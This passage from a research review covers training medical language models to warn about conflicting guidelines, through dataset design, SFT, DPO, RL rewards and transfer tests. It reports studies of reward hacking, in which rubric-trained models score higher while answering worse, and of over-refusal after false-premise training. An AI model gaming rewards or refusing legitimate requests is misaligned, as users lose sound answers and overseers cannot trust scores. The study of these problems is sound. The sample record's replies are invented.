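| Granularity | The answers are compatible but differ in detail | "Pneumonia" and "pneumococcal pneumonia" | 1,020 |
| Ambiguity | One name refers to different things | "MS" for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis | 1,000 |

The last two types are useful for training a model to tell real conflicts from differences in wording, though they are not source conflicts themselves. The temporal label needs care in medicine because a recommendation from 2001 may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time but never true, as the trials of tight glucose control showed.

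About 70% of the items in Yang and colleagues' dataset are unchanged originals. For the rest, GPT-5 wrote conflicting evidence or added dates, but it never decided the correct answer. Where a change could reverse the correct answer, two people independently labelled every item. The team checked 30% of the items where a reversal was unlikely and 10% of the unchanged originals. A medical team could also match the amount of checking to the risk, for instance by having two clinicians read every record that includes a dose.

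### One record, from question to answer

The two WHO thresholds for active labour show what a finished record could contain. The replies below are invented.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | I'm a midwife. A healthy woman in her first labour has regular contractions and is 4 cm dilated. Do I start the labour chart now? |
| Source 1 | WHO midwifery education modules, 2008, page 65: the active phase starts at 4 cm. |
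| Source 2 | WHO *Labour Care Guide* manual, 2020, page 11: the active phase starts at 5 cm. |
| Conflict label | Source conflict; the same organisation changed its advice; the newer source takes priority unless a local rule applies. |
| Poor response 1 | Yes. Active labour begins at 4 cm, so start the chart. |
| Poor response 2 | Guidelines differ on this question. Please consult a professional. |
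| Good response | Not yet, if your ward uses WHO's Labour Care Guide. That guide (2020) starts the active phase at 5 cm, while WHO's 2008 teaching modules used 4 cm. WHO raised the threshold because many healthy women progress slowly before 5 cm, and calling labour active too early can lead to needless treatment to speed it up. Keep checking the mother and baby, and start the chart at 5 cm. If your ward still uses the older chart, the partograph, follow the ward's rule for it. |
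| Matched question | The same woman is 7 cm dilated. Do I start the labour chart now? |
| Response to the matched question | Yes. She is in active labour, so start it now. |

For SFT, the developer would use the question, the two passages and the good response. For DPO, the good response could be preferred and either poor response rejected. The matched question needs its own DPO pair, with the short answer preferred and an unnecessary warning rejected, because otherwise the training would only reward warnings.

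Each record also needs background fields, which let the person writing the response, and later the reviewer, judge which source applies.

| Field | Entry for the labour record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2008 and 2020 | Nobody can tell which threshold replaced the other. |
| Country | International; Britain's NICE uses 4 cm and American obstetricians use 6 cm | The model gives WHO's rule to a midwife whose country has another. |
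| Population | Healthy women whose labour began by itself | The model applies the threshold to women whose labour was induced. |
| Strength of evidence | Observational studies of how healthy labours progress | The model presents 5 cm as more certain than it is. |
| Exact passage | Document, edition and page | A reviewer can't check the wording. |
| Origin of the text | The model or person who wrote each part, the reviewers and the date of the last check | A developer can't trace a repeated mistake to its source. |

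The last field records which model produced each example, as Nazar (2025) advises in *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial for clinicians.

The country field is also why the matched question uses 7 cm. At 5 cm the two WHO documents agree, but a midwife following American guidance would still wait. A developer who knew only the WHO documents could mislabel a 5 cm question as free of conflict.

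Yang and colleagues made their conflict-free versions by removing the passages that disagreed. This is easy at scale, but it leaves fewer passages in the prompt. A model trained on such pairs could therefore learn to warn whenever the prompt is long. The labour questions avoid this because both versions come with the same two documents. A dataset should also include medical equivalents of the marble problem. For example, one source might give a dose as 1,500 mg a day and another as 500 mg every eight hours, which is the same amount.

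Clinicians can't write thousands of such records. Nazar describes a hybrid method in which experts write a small set and a model expands it. The developers of the medical model AlpaCare, for example, used GPT-4 to turn 167 expert-written examples into more than 52,000 instructions. For conflict records, the model could vary the patient, the wording and the user's role but keep the quoted passages and the label unchanged.

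### Reviewing records without removing the disagreement

Nazar recommends training the reviewers together, giving them a trial batch and measuring how often they agree. If agreement is low, the team should clarify the instructions before the review starts. This is harder with conflict records, because two clinicians may disagree for the same reason the sources do. It would help to ask them separately whether the record quotes the sources correctly, whether the sources conflict, and whether the response is safe. Low agreement on the first question suggests careless checking, but low agreement on the last may reflect a real medical dispute.

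Ordinary data work tends to remove such disputes. In *DongYuan*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built 984 training examples that join Chinese and Western diagnoses of digestive disorders, using records from a TCM hospital in Hebei province. A language model summarised each patient's complaint, and two physicians who practise both kinds of medicine corrected the summary. The model then filled in a structured diagnosis, and the physicians and a senior colleague wrote out the reasoning that connects the TCM pattern with the Western findings.

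These records include both diagnoses but mostly omit disagreement about them. The team kept only cases with a clear TCM conclusion, and when the two physicians disagreed, which happened in fewer than 12% of cases, the senior physician decided. The 12,800 preference pairs for DPO then favour responses that reasonably combine Western test results with TCM analysis. They don't obviously reward a response explaining that the two systems would treat the patient differently.

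These choices suited the team's aim of better diagnosis. The model's score on the main diagnostic task rose from 0.55 to 0.75 after SFT and DPO, but none of the benchmark's six tasks is specifically about source conflicts. A team that wanted to teach warnings could start with the disputed cases, keep both physicians' answers and reasons, and remove only the disputes caused by a plain mistake.

ByteDance's *MedXIAOHE* (2026) describes a medical model whose training data also leave out conflicts, in this case between a user's instructions rather than between medical sources. To teach the model to follow complicated requests, the team broke medical tasks into basic instructions and sampled only "conflict-free combinations" of them. A model trained only on compatible instructions gets no practice in telling a user that two demands can't both be met. At a later stage, the team did add conflict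 scenarios in longer conversations to make the model follow instructions more consistently.

Another step in the same project could hide source conflicts more directly. When several models gave substantially different answers to a question, medically trained annotators checked the facts and ranked the answers. This can help catch errors, but if the models differed because guidelines differ, the new model would learn from the ranking to prefer one guideline without mentioning the other. Adding the question "Could both answers be right under different guidelines?" to the annotators' form would identify those cases as candidates for conflict records.

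### Keeping some conflicts for testing

Han and colleagues split the data for their detector at random. Versions of one question could therefore land in both the training and the test data, and the model could pass the test by remembering that 5 cm replaced 4 cm. Gatto and colleagues could not set aside data for tuning their model without risking a similar leak, because the same piece of advice appeared in several of their pairs.

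Li and colleagues kept the patients in their SFT, DPO and test data separate. That works for diagnosis, but two patients can raise the same guideline conflict, so for warnings the developer should group records by the underlying disagreement. Every version of the labour question, including translations and matched questions, then goes to the same side of the split. The two sides can still be balanced, as Tang and colleagues did when they used 90% of their problems for training and 10% for testing, with the same mix of subjects and numbers of valid answers in both.

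### Outdated labels and copied phrases

A correct record can become wrong when a guideline changes. For instance, any record based on the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2016 advice on mammograms went out of date when the task force issued its 2024 statement. Nazar advises updating medical training data continually, which is practical only if a team can find the affected records quickly. In Ren's guideline library, each passage has a code calculated from its text, so a reworded passage gets a new code. If training records stored these codes, a program could list every record that depends on a passage no longer in the current edition.

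Correcting a training record doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Including the source passages in each training prompt reduces this risk, because the model can learn to compare the documents it is given instead of memorising which threshold is right. But a model trained only this way doesn't learn to handle conflicts in its stored knowledge, so it may fail to mention a French guideline, for example, when no document is attached. A dataset probably needs records both with and without source passages, with more frequent checks on those without.

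If every good response begins its warning with "Guidelines differ on this question", the model may learn to repeat the sentence without learning when it applies. Something similar seems to have happened with classifiers trained on the 2022 dataset. Crowd workers often created conditional conflicts by adding a clause with "if". The classifiers then raised false alarms on harmless advice containing such phrases, and missed "Don't exercise on an empty stomach", which states a condition without "if".

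Varying the opening sentences helps, but a model can still learn ten stock phrases. Rejected responses that contain a warning phrase but no useful information, such as the second poor one in the labour record, address the problem more directly. Developers can also check the trained model by swapping the dates of the two sources in a test question. The threshold it recommends should then change, but a model that has only memorised a warning will repeat it unchanged.

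## Which training methods change how a model handles conflicts?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning can all change what a model does when sources conflict. In the most relevant medical study, DPO combined with retrieval worked best, but it taught models to choose current advice, not to warn users that sources disagreed. Other researchers have rewarded models for refusing, answering correctly, expressing well-judged confidence or meeting long lists of clinical criteria. None of these studies trained a medical model to warn users about conflicts and then tested whether it did.

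### What each method rewards

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers to each question, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.

| Method | What it rewards | Use for warnings | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reproducing a written response | Show the model good warnings and good direct answers | It copies the wording of a warning without learning when to give one |
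| DPO | Favouring one written response over another | Prefer a warning to a one-sided answer, and a direct answer to a needless warning | It learns a superficial difference, such as length, or the preferred response itself becomes less likely |
| RL | A high score for the model's own answer | Score warnings where sources conflict and direct answers where they don't | It finds a way to score well without helping the reader |

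*Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO, the order the ZhiFangDanTai team also used. In one task, the model had to apply a fixed rule that a passage described a urinary infection if it mentioned both white cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. SFT raised Llama3-8B's F1 score on this task from 0.63 to 0.98, and adding DPO didn't improve it further. Another task, deciding whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer a patient's message, takes more judgement. SFT raised the score on that task only from 0.55 to 0.58, while adding DPO raised it to 0.74. DPO needed two to four times as much computing time.

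Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while the rejected examples used in DPO help a model learn subtler patterns. No particular phrase marks a conflict, so deciding when to warn is more like their task of sorting messages than their task of spotting infections. This is a reason to try DPO after SFT, but none of their tasks involved conflicting sources, and DPO did not help their other model, Mistral-7B, judge how urgent a message was.

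### Teaching judgement with SFT

SFT can teach some judgement if the training responses spell out the reasoning. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Evidence to Judgment*, using general web questions and four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. In each training response, the model first judges whether each document supports an answer. It then names the type of conflict, using Cattan and colleagues' five types, and either answers with citations or refuses because the evidence is insufficient. The team trained the models on 862 examples and tested them on 736 others.

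Training raised every model's F1 score for refusing at the right times from at most 0.43 to at least 0.83. The trained models did about as well with a 40-word prompt as with a 1,965-word one, so they no longer needed detailed instructions. That matters for warnings because a patient won't write a prompt asking the model to look for conflicts.

The team also trained two of the models on the same examples without the written reasoning. With the short prompt, these versions did worse on every measure, and the largest gap was in the share of refusals that were necessary. They had learned to refuse but were worse at judging when, and a model trained only on finished warnings could fail in the same way. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the versions with reasoning had 3% to 6% more training examples.)

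Refusing to answer doesn't warn the user that sources conflict. The closest measure of a warning is whether the answer suits the type of conflict, for example by summarising both sides of a real dispute. On average, training raised that score by only about 5 percentage points, and the judge models agreed only moderately with people when scoring it (a kappa of 0.41). Telling the trained models the correct type of conflict added about 1 point more. SFT therefore changed whether the models answered much more than how they handled a dispute.

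### Choosing current advice with DPO

The main medical evidence on DPO comes from ConflictMedQA, a test that Wu and colleagues published in November 2025 and had earlier called DriftMedQA. They took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025 and wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each.

| What they changed | Pairs | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
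| Which patients the advice covers | 22 | Adults under 60, or adults under 70 |
| A diagnostic threshold | 42 | Long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) of at least 6.5%, or at least 7.0% |
| How to deliver care | 32 | Lifelong monitoring, or short-term monitoring |
| The strength of the advice | 53 | "Not recommended", or "recommended" |
| The treatment | 46 | Metformin, or a GLP-1 drug |

Because the team invented the outdated versions, the test measures whether a model detects altered advice. It doesn't measure how strongly a model favors advice from real past guidelines, such as tight glucose control, which may appear many times in its training text.

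A language model turned each of the 390 statements into 11 patient scenarios. Ten included a social or psychological influence, such as a patient's self-diagnosis, and one did not. In each of the 4,290 scenarios, the tested model had to endorse or reject the advice.

GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. The average of those two rates, 65%, was the best of the seven models, but a program that endorsed everything would score 50%. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% of the current advice and rejected 28% of the outdated advice. Ministral-8B rejected the most outdated advice, at 80%, but its average was at most 60%, so it endorsed at most about 40% of the current advice. Much of the difference between these models seems to come from how readily they endorse advice, whether current or outdated.

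Wu and colleagues also measured how often a model contradicted itself. Among the pairs in which it endorsed at least one version, they counted the share in which it endorsed both. They then tried to reduce these errors with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and DPO. For RAG, they built a library of the 195 current recommendations and added the two closest matches to each prompt. For DPO, they trained three small models to prefer responses that endorsed the current version over responses that endorsed the outdated one. They continued until each model answered every pair correctly, then tested the models on the scenarios.

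| Share of pairs with both versions endorsed | Llama-3-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| RAG alone | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| DPO alone | 0.43 | below 0.34 |
| RAG and DPO | 0.26 | 0.10 |

RAG alone made both of these models contradict themselves more often, even though the library held only correct advice and the search found the right passage 92% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that a retrieved passage can make a model more likely to agree with flawed advice if the detail that rules it out doesn't stand out. Suppose the HbA1c threshold for diagnosing diabetes is 7.0% in a scenario and 6.5% in the retrieved passage. The two statements share nearly all their words, so a small model may take the passage as support for the scenario. The passage also makes the model more likely to endorse the correct threshold, so it endorses both. DPO may have taught the models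 to attend to the detail that differs, which would explain why retrieval helped after DPO, but the team didn't test this.

The DPO result is less general than it looks, because the models were tested on new scenarios but the same 195 conflicts they had trained on. All seven models also date from 2024. Most importantly, the training rewarded choosing current advice, and no preferred response explained that an older threshold existed or that a clinic might still use it. That is reasonable when one guideline has replaced another, but when committees disagree, as they do on mammograms at 42, it would teach a model to give one committee's advice and leave out the other's.

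### Training data that contradicts the model

A training example can also conflict with the model's stored knowledge. Two methods from the same research group reduce the influence of such examples. Both are meant to make answers more accurate, and the group didn't test how either one affects warnings.

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *KaFT*, give these examples less weight. They used 10,178 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. For each question, they put the options in ten different orders and sampled ten answers per order. The share of these 100 answers that matched the answer key became the question's score, so a low score means a large conflict. They sorted the questions by score into four equal groups and multiplied the training loss by a weight *R*:

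| Group | Weight *R* |
|---|---|
| Lowest scores (most conflict) | 0.1 |
| Next lowest | 0.5 |
| Next highest | 1 |
| Highest scores (least conflict) | 1 |

A question in the first group therefore counts a tenth as much as one in the last. When the team trained Llama3-8B only on the first group, it averaged 27% across six medical tests, which is close to guessing on four-option questions, compared with 54% after training on randomly chosen questions. Still, the models did better when a quarter of the group was kept than when all of it was removed. Training with the weights raised Llama3-8B's average from 54.6% under ordinary SFT to 56.0%, and Mistral-7B's from 46.6% to 49.0%. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters.

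Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection*, filter out training examples instead. Their method, KDS, picks 5,000 medical examples from 49,000. The model answers each question ten times, and a smaller model checks how many of them support the reference answer. For one question, the reference placed a step of potassium absorption in one part of the kidney, while the model's answers named two other parts, so the example scored low.

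KDS can also measure whether the ten answers agree with one another. It groups answers with the same meaning and calculates the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ,

where *p*ₜ is the share of answers in group *t*. If all ten agree, *H* is 0. If they split evenly between two positions, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it reaches its maximum of 2.30. KDS favours examples with low entropy. With both measures combined, Llama-3-8B averaged 49.9% on medical tests, compared with 48.1% for 5,000 random examples and 47.0% for the full set.

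Both methods could make a model worse at noticing disagreement. Suppose a model has learned WHO's older 4 cm threshold for active labour, and a training example gives 5 cm. KaFT would probably reduce the weight of the correction, and KDS would probably drop it. KDS could also remove examples about disputes. If a model gives 40 as the starting age for mammograms in half its answers and 50 in the other half, its entropy rises and the example scores worse, even though the split may reflect a real disagreement between guidelines. A reference answer that describes the dispute would also score badly, because a confident answer that names one age doesn't support it.

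One of the group's own tests adds to this concern. The original Qwen2.5-7B answered 75% of fake medical questions correctly. That fell to 53% after training on random examples and to between 51% and 56% after training on KDS selections, so the filter did little to restore the model's ability to spot that something was wrong.

The same scores could help a developer who wants the model to warn users about conflicts. Low agreement with a reference answer, or a split among the model's own answers, can mean that the model lacks knowledge of the subject or that its training text contained two positions on it. A clinician could check which it is and turn the real disputes into conflict records, though neither study tried this.

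### Rewarding one correct answer with RL

Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, used RL to train models on conflicting documents, though not medical ones. An answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The model writes five answers to each question, and training compares each reward *r* with the average μ and standard deviation σ of the five:

advantage = (*r* − μ)/σ.

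If one answer in five is correct, μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.4. The correct answer then has an advantage of 2 and becomes more likely, while the other four each have an advantage of −0.5 and become less likely. If all five are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing about which answer was better.

This reward would discourage warnings, because an answer that reports two positions doesn't match a reference that contains one. A developer would need a different reward but could still use the study's findings on mixing types of conflict. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B first on conflicts between documents and then on conflicts with stored knowledge, it scored 71% on document conflicts and 77% on stored-knowledge conflicts. In the opposite order it scored 80% and 69%, so each time it did better on the type it was trained on last. Their method trains on both types together and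 gives extra training on whichever type currently produces the weaker learning signal. With this method, the model scored 82% and 83%. A medical team could likewise track outdated guidelines and clashes between medical theories separately, so that the easier type doesn't dominate the training.

### Rewarding clinicians' criteria

A good warning can be worded in many ways, so a rubric (a list of scoring criteria) suits warnings better than a reference answer. Researchers have already used HealthBench's rubrics for training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and testing on the other 1,000. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes training on HealthBench Consensus, whose criteria include responding appropriately under uncertainty. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that physicians agree on, which makes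 the grading more reliable but may leave out the questions on which they disagree.

A model can learn to satisfy a rubric while its answers get worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with RL on medical rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the separate consensus criteria, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. A language model did the scoring, but judges from two model families also preferred the original model's answers when shown no rubric. SFT on related rubric data didn't cause the same drop.

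The researchers blame the usual practice of scoring answers by adding up points. A reminder to drink fluids can earn as many points as a correct decision about emergency care, and it is easier to produce. Similarly, a model could leave out a dispute between guidelines and recover the lost points with general health advice.

Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria: the answer mentions the dispute, describes both positions correctly and fits its advice to the patient. Suppose also that success on one doesn't affect the others. If the model meets each of the other two half the time, raising its success on the third by 10 percentage points adds 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% of the group's points, compared with 3.3% under simple addition. If it meets each of the other two 90% of the time, the same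 improvement adds 8.1%. Grouping therefore rewards an improvement most when it completes a warning that already meets the other criteria. With such groups, each set to lose its credit for a serious failure, Qwen3-4B scored 35.0 on the detailed criteria and 36.8 on the consensus ones. The consensus score was better than with simple addition but still well below the untrained model's.

The grader can also fail. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak and a strong grader with a panel of three leading models. During training with the weak grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. About 17% of wrongly credited cases contained the main claim but lacked a required reason, contrast or qualifier. This matters for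 warnings because a response that only states "guidelines differ" might earn full credit without explaining who disagrees or why. Judges without a rubric preferred the original model even to the one trained with the strong grader.

### Rewarding well-judged confidence

RL can also teach a model to state how confident it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had models give a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. With *y* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

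*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the model's true chance of being correct is *p* and it states a confidence of *q*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². This is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model earns the most by stating its true chance of being correct. In experiments, ordinary RL made confidence less accurate, while this reward made it more accurate.

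The formula needs the *y* at the front. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that when a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained on the penalty alone, its accuracy fell to roughly zero while its calibration score became almost perfect. The model gave wrong answers and said it had no confidence in them. A reward for warnings needs a similar safeguard, so that a model can't earn points by doubting everything.

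Medical teams have begun to use such rewards. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that attaches a confidence score to a whole report or to each sentence, so that a radiologist can check the doubtful parts first. Training penalized the clinical assistant in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) more for confident mistakes than for hesitant ones.

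But a model's confidence in an answer is different from its estimate of whether sources disagree. To train warnings, a developer could keep the formula's penalty but have the model estimate the probability that sources conflict, using clinicians' labels as the truth, though this is still only a proposal.

### When is a warning worth giving?

Once a model can estimate the probability *p* that sources conflict, someone has to decide how high it must be before the model warns. Let *c* be the cost of a false alarm and *m* the cost of missing a real conflict. If the model warns, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. If it gives a direct answer, the expected cost is *pm*. Warning is better when

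(1 − *p*)*c* < *pm*, which means *p* > *c*/(*c* + *m*).

The costs below are invented.

| Question | *c* | *m* | Warn when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What time of day to take a vitamin | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Whether to have a mammogram at 42 | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| A drug dose for a newborn | 1 | 49 | 2% |

Suppose the model assigns a 30% probability to a conflict in the mammogram question. The expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for a warning and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for a direct answer, so the model should warn. At 10%, the expected losses are 0.9 and 0.4, so it should answer directly.

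A developer could use RL to penalize both errors, subtracting *c* from the reward for each false alarm and *m* for each missed conflict. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a similar scheme for abstention. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. Each fixed penalty teaches only one threshold, but a medical assistant would need different thresholds for vitamins and newborn doses.

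RL may not find the right behaviour even with sensible penalties. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) explains that a model can drift towards refusing when it almost never produces a correct answer during training, because it has almost no successes to learn from. A model that rarely writes a good warning could have the same problem. Starting with SFT on good warnings would give RL some successes to build on.

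The threshold also works only if *p* is accurate, and a balanced training set can distort *p*. Suppose half of the training questions involve a conflict, but only 5% of real ones do. The odds of a conflict are then 1 to 1 in training and 1 to 19 in use, so the developer should divide the model's odds by 19. An estimate of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes odds of 4 to 19, or about 17%. This is just below the 20% threshold, so the model would no longer warn about the mammogram.

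False alarms can also become more harmful if readers see too many and start to ignore warnings. In the mammogram example, raising *c* from 1 to 3 moves the threshold from 20% to 43%. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to read a correct warning. If we count that time as a harm of size *k*, the threshold becomes *c*/(*c* + *m* − *k*), so with *c* and *k* both at 1 and *m* at 4, it rises from 20% to 25%.

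## Does the behaviour carry over to clinical questions the model has not seen?

A conflict dataset might cover a few hundred disagreements, but users will ask about many more. Related skills sometimes carry over to new topics. Two models trained to refuse illogical requests about common drugs also refused them about cancer drugs, singers and places. Trained abstention carries over less reliably, and in one experiment it almost disappeared outside the training subject. None of these studies trained a medical model to give conflict warnings and then tested it on held-out conflicts, so they don't show how far such warnings carry over.

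### How new is a new question?

A question can be new in several ways. Suppose a developer has trained a model on the two WHO thresholds for active labour and on other pairs of old and new guidelines.

| What is new | Example | What a good result would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | "4 cm, contracting well. Chart yet?" | The model recognises only the sentences it trained on. |
| The patient | Another woman, in her third labour, is 4 cm dilated. | The model matches the details of one case. |
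| The conflict | Two textbooks disagree about blood sugar in intensive care because one is older. | The model has memorised that 5 cm replaced 4 cm. |
| The kind of conflict | French and American guidelines, both current, disagree about a brain scan. | The model only looks for the later date. |
| The specialty or language | A kidney specialist asks in Turkish about a changed guideline. | The model warns only about childbirth, or only in English. |
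| The date | A guideline published after training contradicts an older one. | The model can report only the disputes in its training text. |

These levels aren't strictly ordered by difficulty. A familiar kind of conflict in a new specialty may be easier for the model than a new kind of conflict in midwifery.

Most of the work described so far falls near the top of the table or outside it. ConflictMedQA tested new patients with known conflicts. Mishra and colleagues tested new questions with familiar types of conflict, though not specifically in medicine. Göz and colleagues compared Turkish with English in models with no special training on conflicts. ZhiFangDanTai didn't test warnings.

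### Refusing a request with a false premise

The closest medical experiment on transfer concerns false premises. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a persuasive letter saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and people should take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, so the letter would be false. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, so lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain why a model would write the letter.

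The team tested five models on 50 drugs, ranging from very common to fairly rare. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter every time. Llama3-8B wrote it for 47 of the 50 drugs, and Llama3-70B refused 21 times. When the team told the models that they could refuse and reminded them to recall how the two names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and explained the error. Llama3-8B also refused far more often, but in 33 cases it gave no correct reason.

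Chen and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to get the same behaviour without the hints. They trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on 300 examples, three for each of the 50 drugs in each direction (brand to generic and generic to brand). GPT models that had received the hints wrote the responses. Training Llama3-8B took less than an hour and would cost under $10 on rented computers. The table shows how the fine-tuned models handled 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data.

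| Model | Refused | Refused and gave the correct reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before training | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after training | 100 | 79 |
| Llama3-8B, before training | 30 | 0 |
| Llama3-8B, after training | 99 | 70 |

The trained models did similarly well with performers, writers who use pen names, and places. This is good evidence that the behaviour transfers to new subjects, but every request contained the same kind of error, which was to treat two names for one thing as if they were two things. The team didn't test other kinds of false premise, such as an impossible dose.

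Every request in these tests also deserved a refusal, so a model that had learned to refuse all requests for such letters would have scored 100%. Correct reasons are better evidence that the models had recognised the error, but 21% of GPT-4o-mini's answers and 30% of Llama3-8B's lacked them.

Chen and colleagues tested for needless refusals with 20 legitimate requests: 10 based on real drug recalls, 5 on hypothetical cancelled events and 5 on real government announcements. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. The researchers concluded that the training had not caused over-refusal, because the models complied with most requests and explained their refusals. That seems generous, since Llama3-8B refused 40% of the requests and both models refused more often than before training. With only 20 requests, the true compliance rate could plausibly be from 53% to 89% for GPT-4o-mini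 and from 39% to 78% for Llama3-8B.

The training did little harm to general ability. Scores barely changed on ten benchmarks, including three medical licensing exams. But none of those benchmarks would have revealed the refused drug recalls.

To reject a false premise or warn about a conflict between sources, a model has to use what it already knows to question a request, even though the user hasn't asked it to. Chen and colleagues show that a few hundred examples can make that happen more often. But the correct response to a false premise is to reject it, which isn't always true of a request that takes one side of a conflict. Suppose a clinic asks for a leaflet explaining why yearly mammograms are better than two-yearly ones. Refusing would be wrong, because the American College of Radiology recommends yearly scans. The model should write the leaflet and mention that the US Preventive Services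 Task Force advises otherwise, and why. Training on refusals alone could even make a model reject a position that a respected body holds.

### Kinds of conflict left out of training

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection*, held out whole kinds of conflict, though not medical ones. The conflicts were between a developer's standing instruction, such as "answer in JSON" (a data format), and a user's request, such as "answer in plain prose". They trained a small detector to flag responses that broke the developer's instruction, but did not train the language model itself to warn anyone.

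The detector reads the model's internal numbers after it has written a response and converts them into two outputs, *f*₁ and *f*₂. It combines these into a score called energy:

*E* = −log(exp(*f*₁) + exp(*f*₂)).

Training raises the energy of responses that break the instruction above that of responses that follow it. For one response of each sort, the loss is

max(0, 1 + *E*(follows) − *E*(breaks)).

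If the two energies are −4 and −3.5, the loss is 0.5 and training pushes them apart. If they are −4 and −1, the gap is already wide enough, so the loss is 0.

The training data covered eight kinds of instruction, including ones about letter case, digits, sentence count and the language of the answer. The test on unseen instructions used three other kinds: identifying a language, translating and extracting verbs. The table shows the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of the broken instructions.

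| Language model | Kinds seen in training | Unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15.7% | 18.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 35.1% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.3% | 10.3% |

The detector still worked on unseen kinds, and for all five models it raised fewer false alarms than the other methods tested. But its false-alarm rate rose from its level on familiar kinds for every model, and rose sixfold for Mistral-7B. If 5% of real cases were conflicts, 65% of the Mistral-7B detector's alarms would be correct on familiar kinds, but only 23% on unseen ones.

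The results on unseen kinds of conflict may also be optimistic, because setting the alarm threshold to catch exactly 95% of violations requires labelled examples of those violations. A developer who has never seen a kind of conflict has no such examples, and a threshold set on familiar kinds might catch many more or many fewer than 95%.

A medical version of this experiment would train on, say, outdated advice and national differences, then test on disputes between traditional Chinese medicine (TCM) and biomedicine. The drop could well be larger, because recognising that two medical theories conflict takes knowledge of both, whereas a simple program can check whether an answer is in JSON.

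### Does trained abstention transfer?

Researchers have studied abstention for longer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, for instance because a detail is missing or the premise is false. They tested 20 models as released. On MediQ, a set of clinical questions with missing patient information, the models almost never abstained when they should have.

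Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway. In another model family, Tülu 3, SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO) mostly improved abstention, but reinforcement learning (RL) that rewarded correct answers then reduced it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date. The finding about rewards is more durable, because training that gives no reward for "I can't tell" favours guessing.

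Those models had no special training in abstention. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to abstain on questions about dates, such as who was married to whom in a given year, and then tested them on other subjects. One test used reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD, including 1,531 that the passage did not answer.

| Model | Correct abstentions on SQuAD | Needless abstentions on SQuAD |
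|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, after SFT | 1,052 | 665 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, after SFT on written reasoning, then RL | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 193 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after SFT | 1,062 | 330 |

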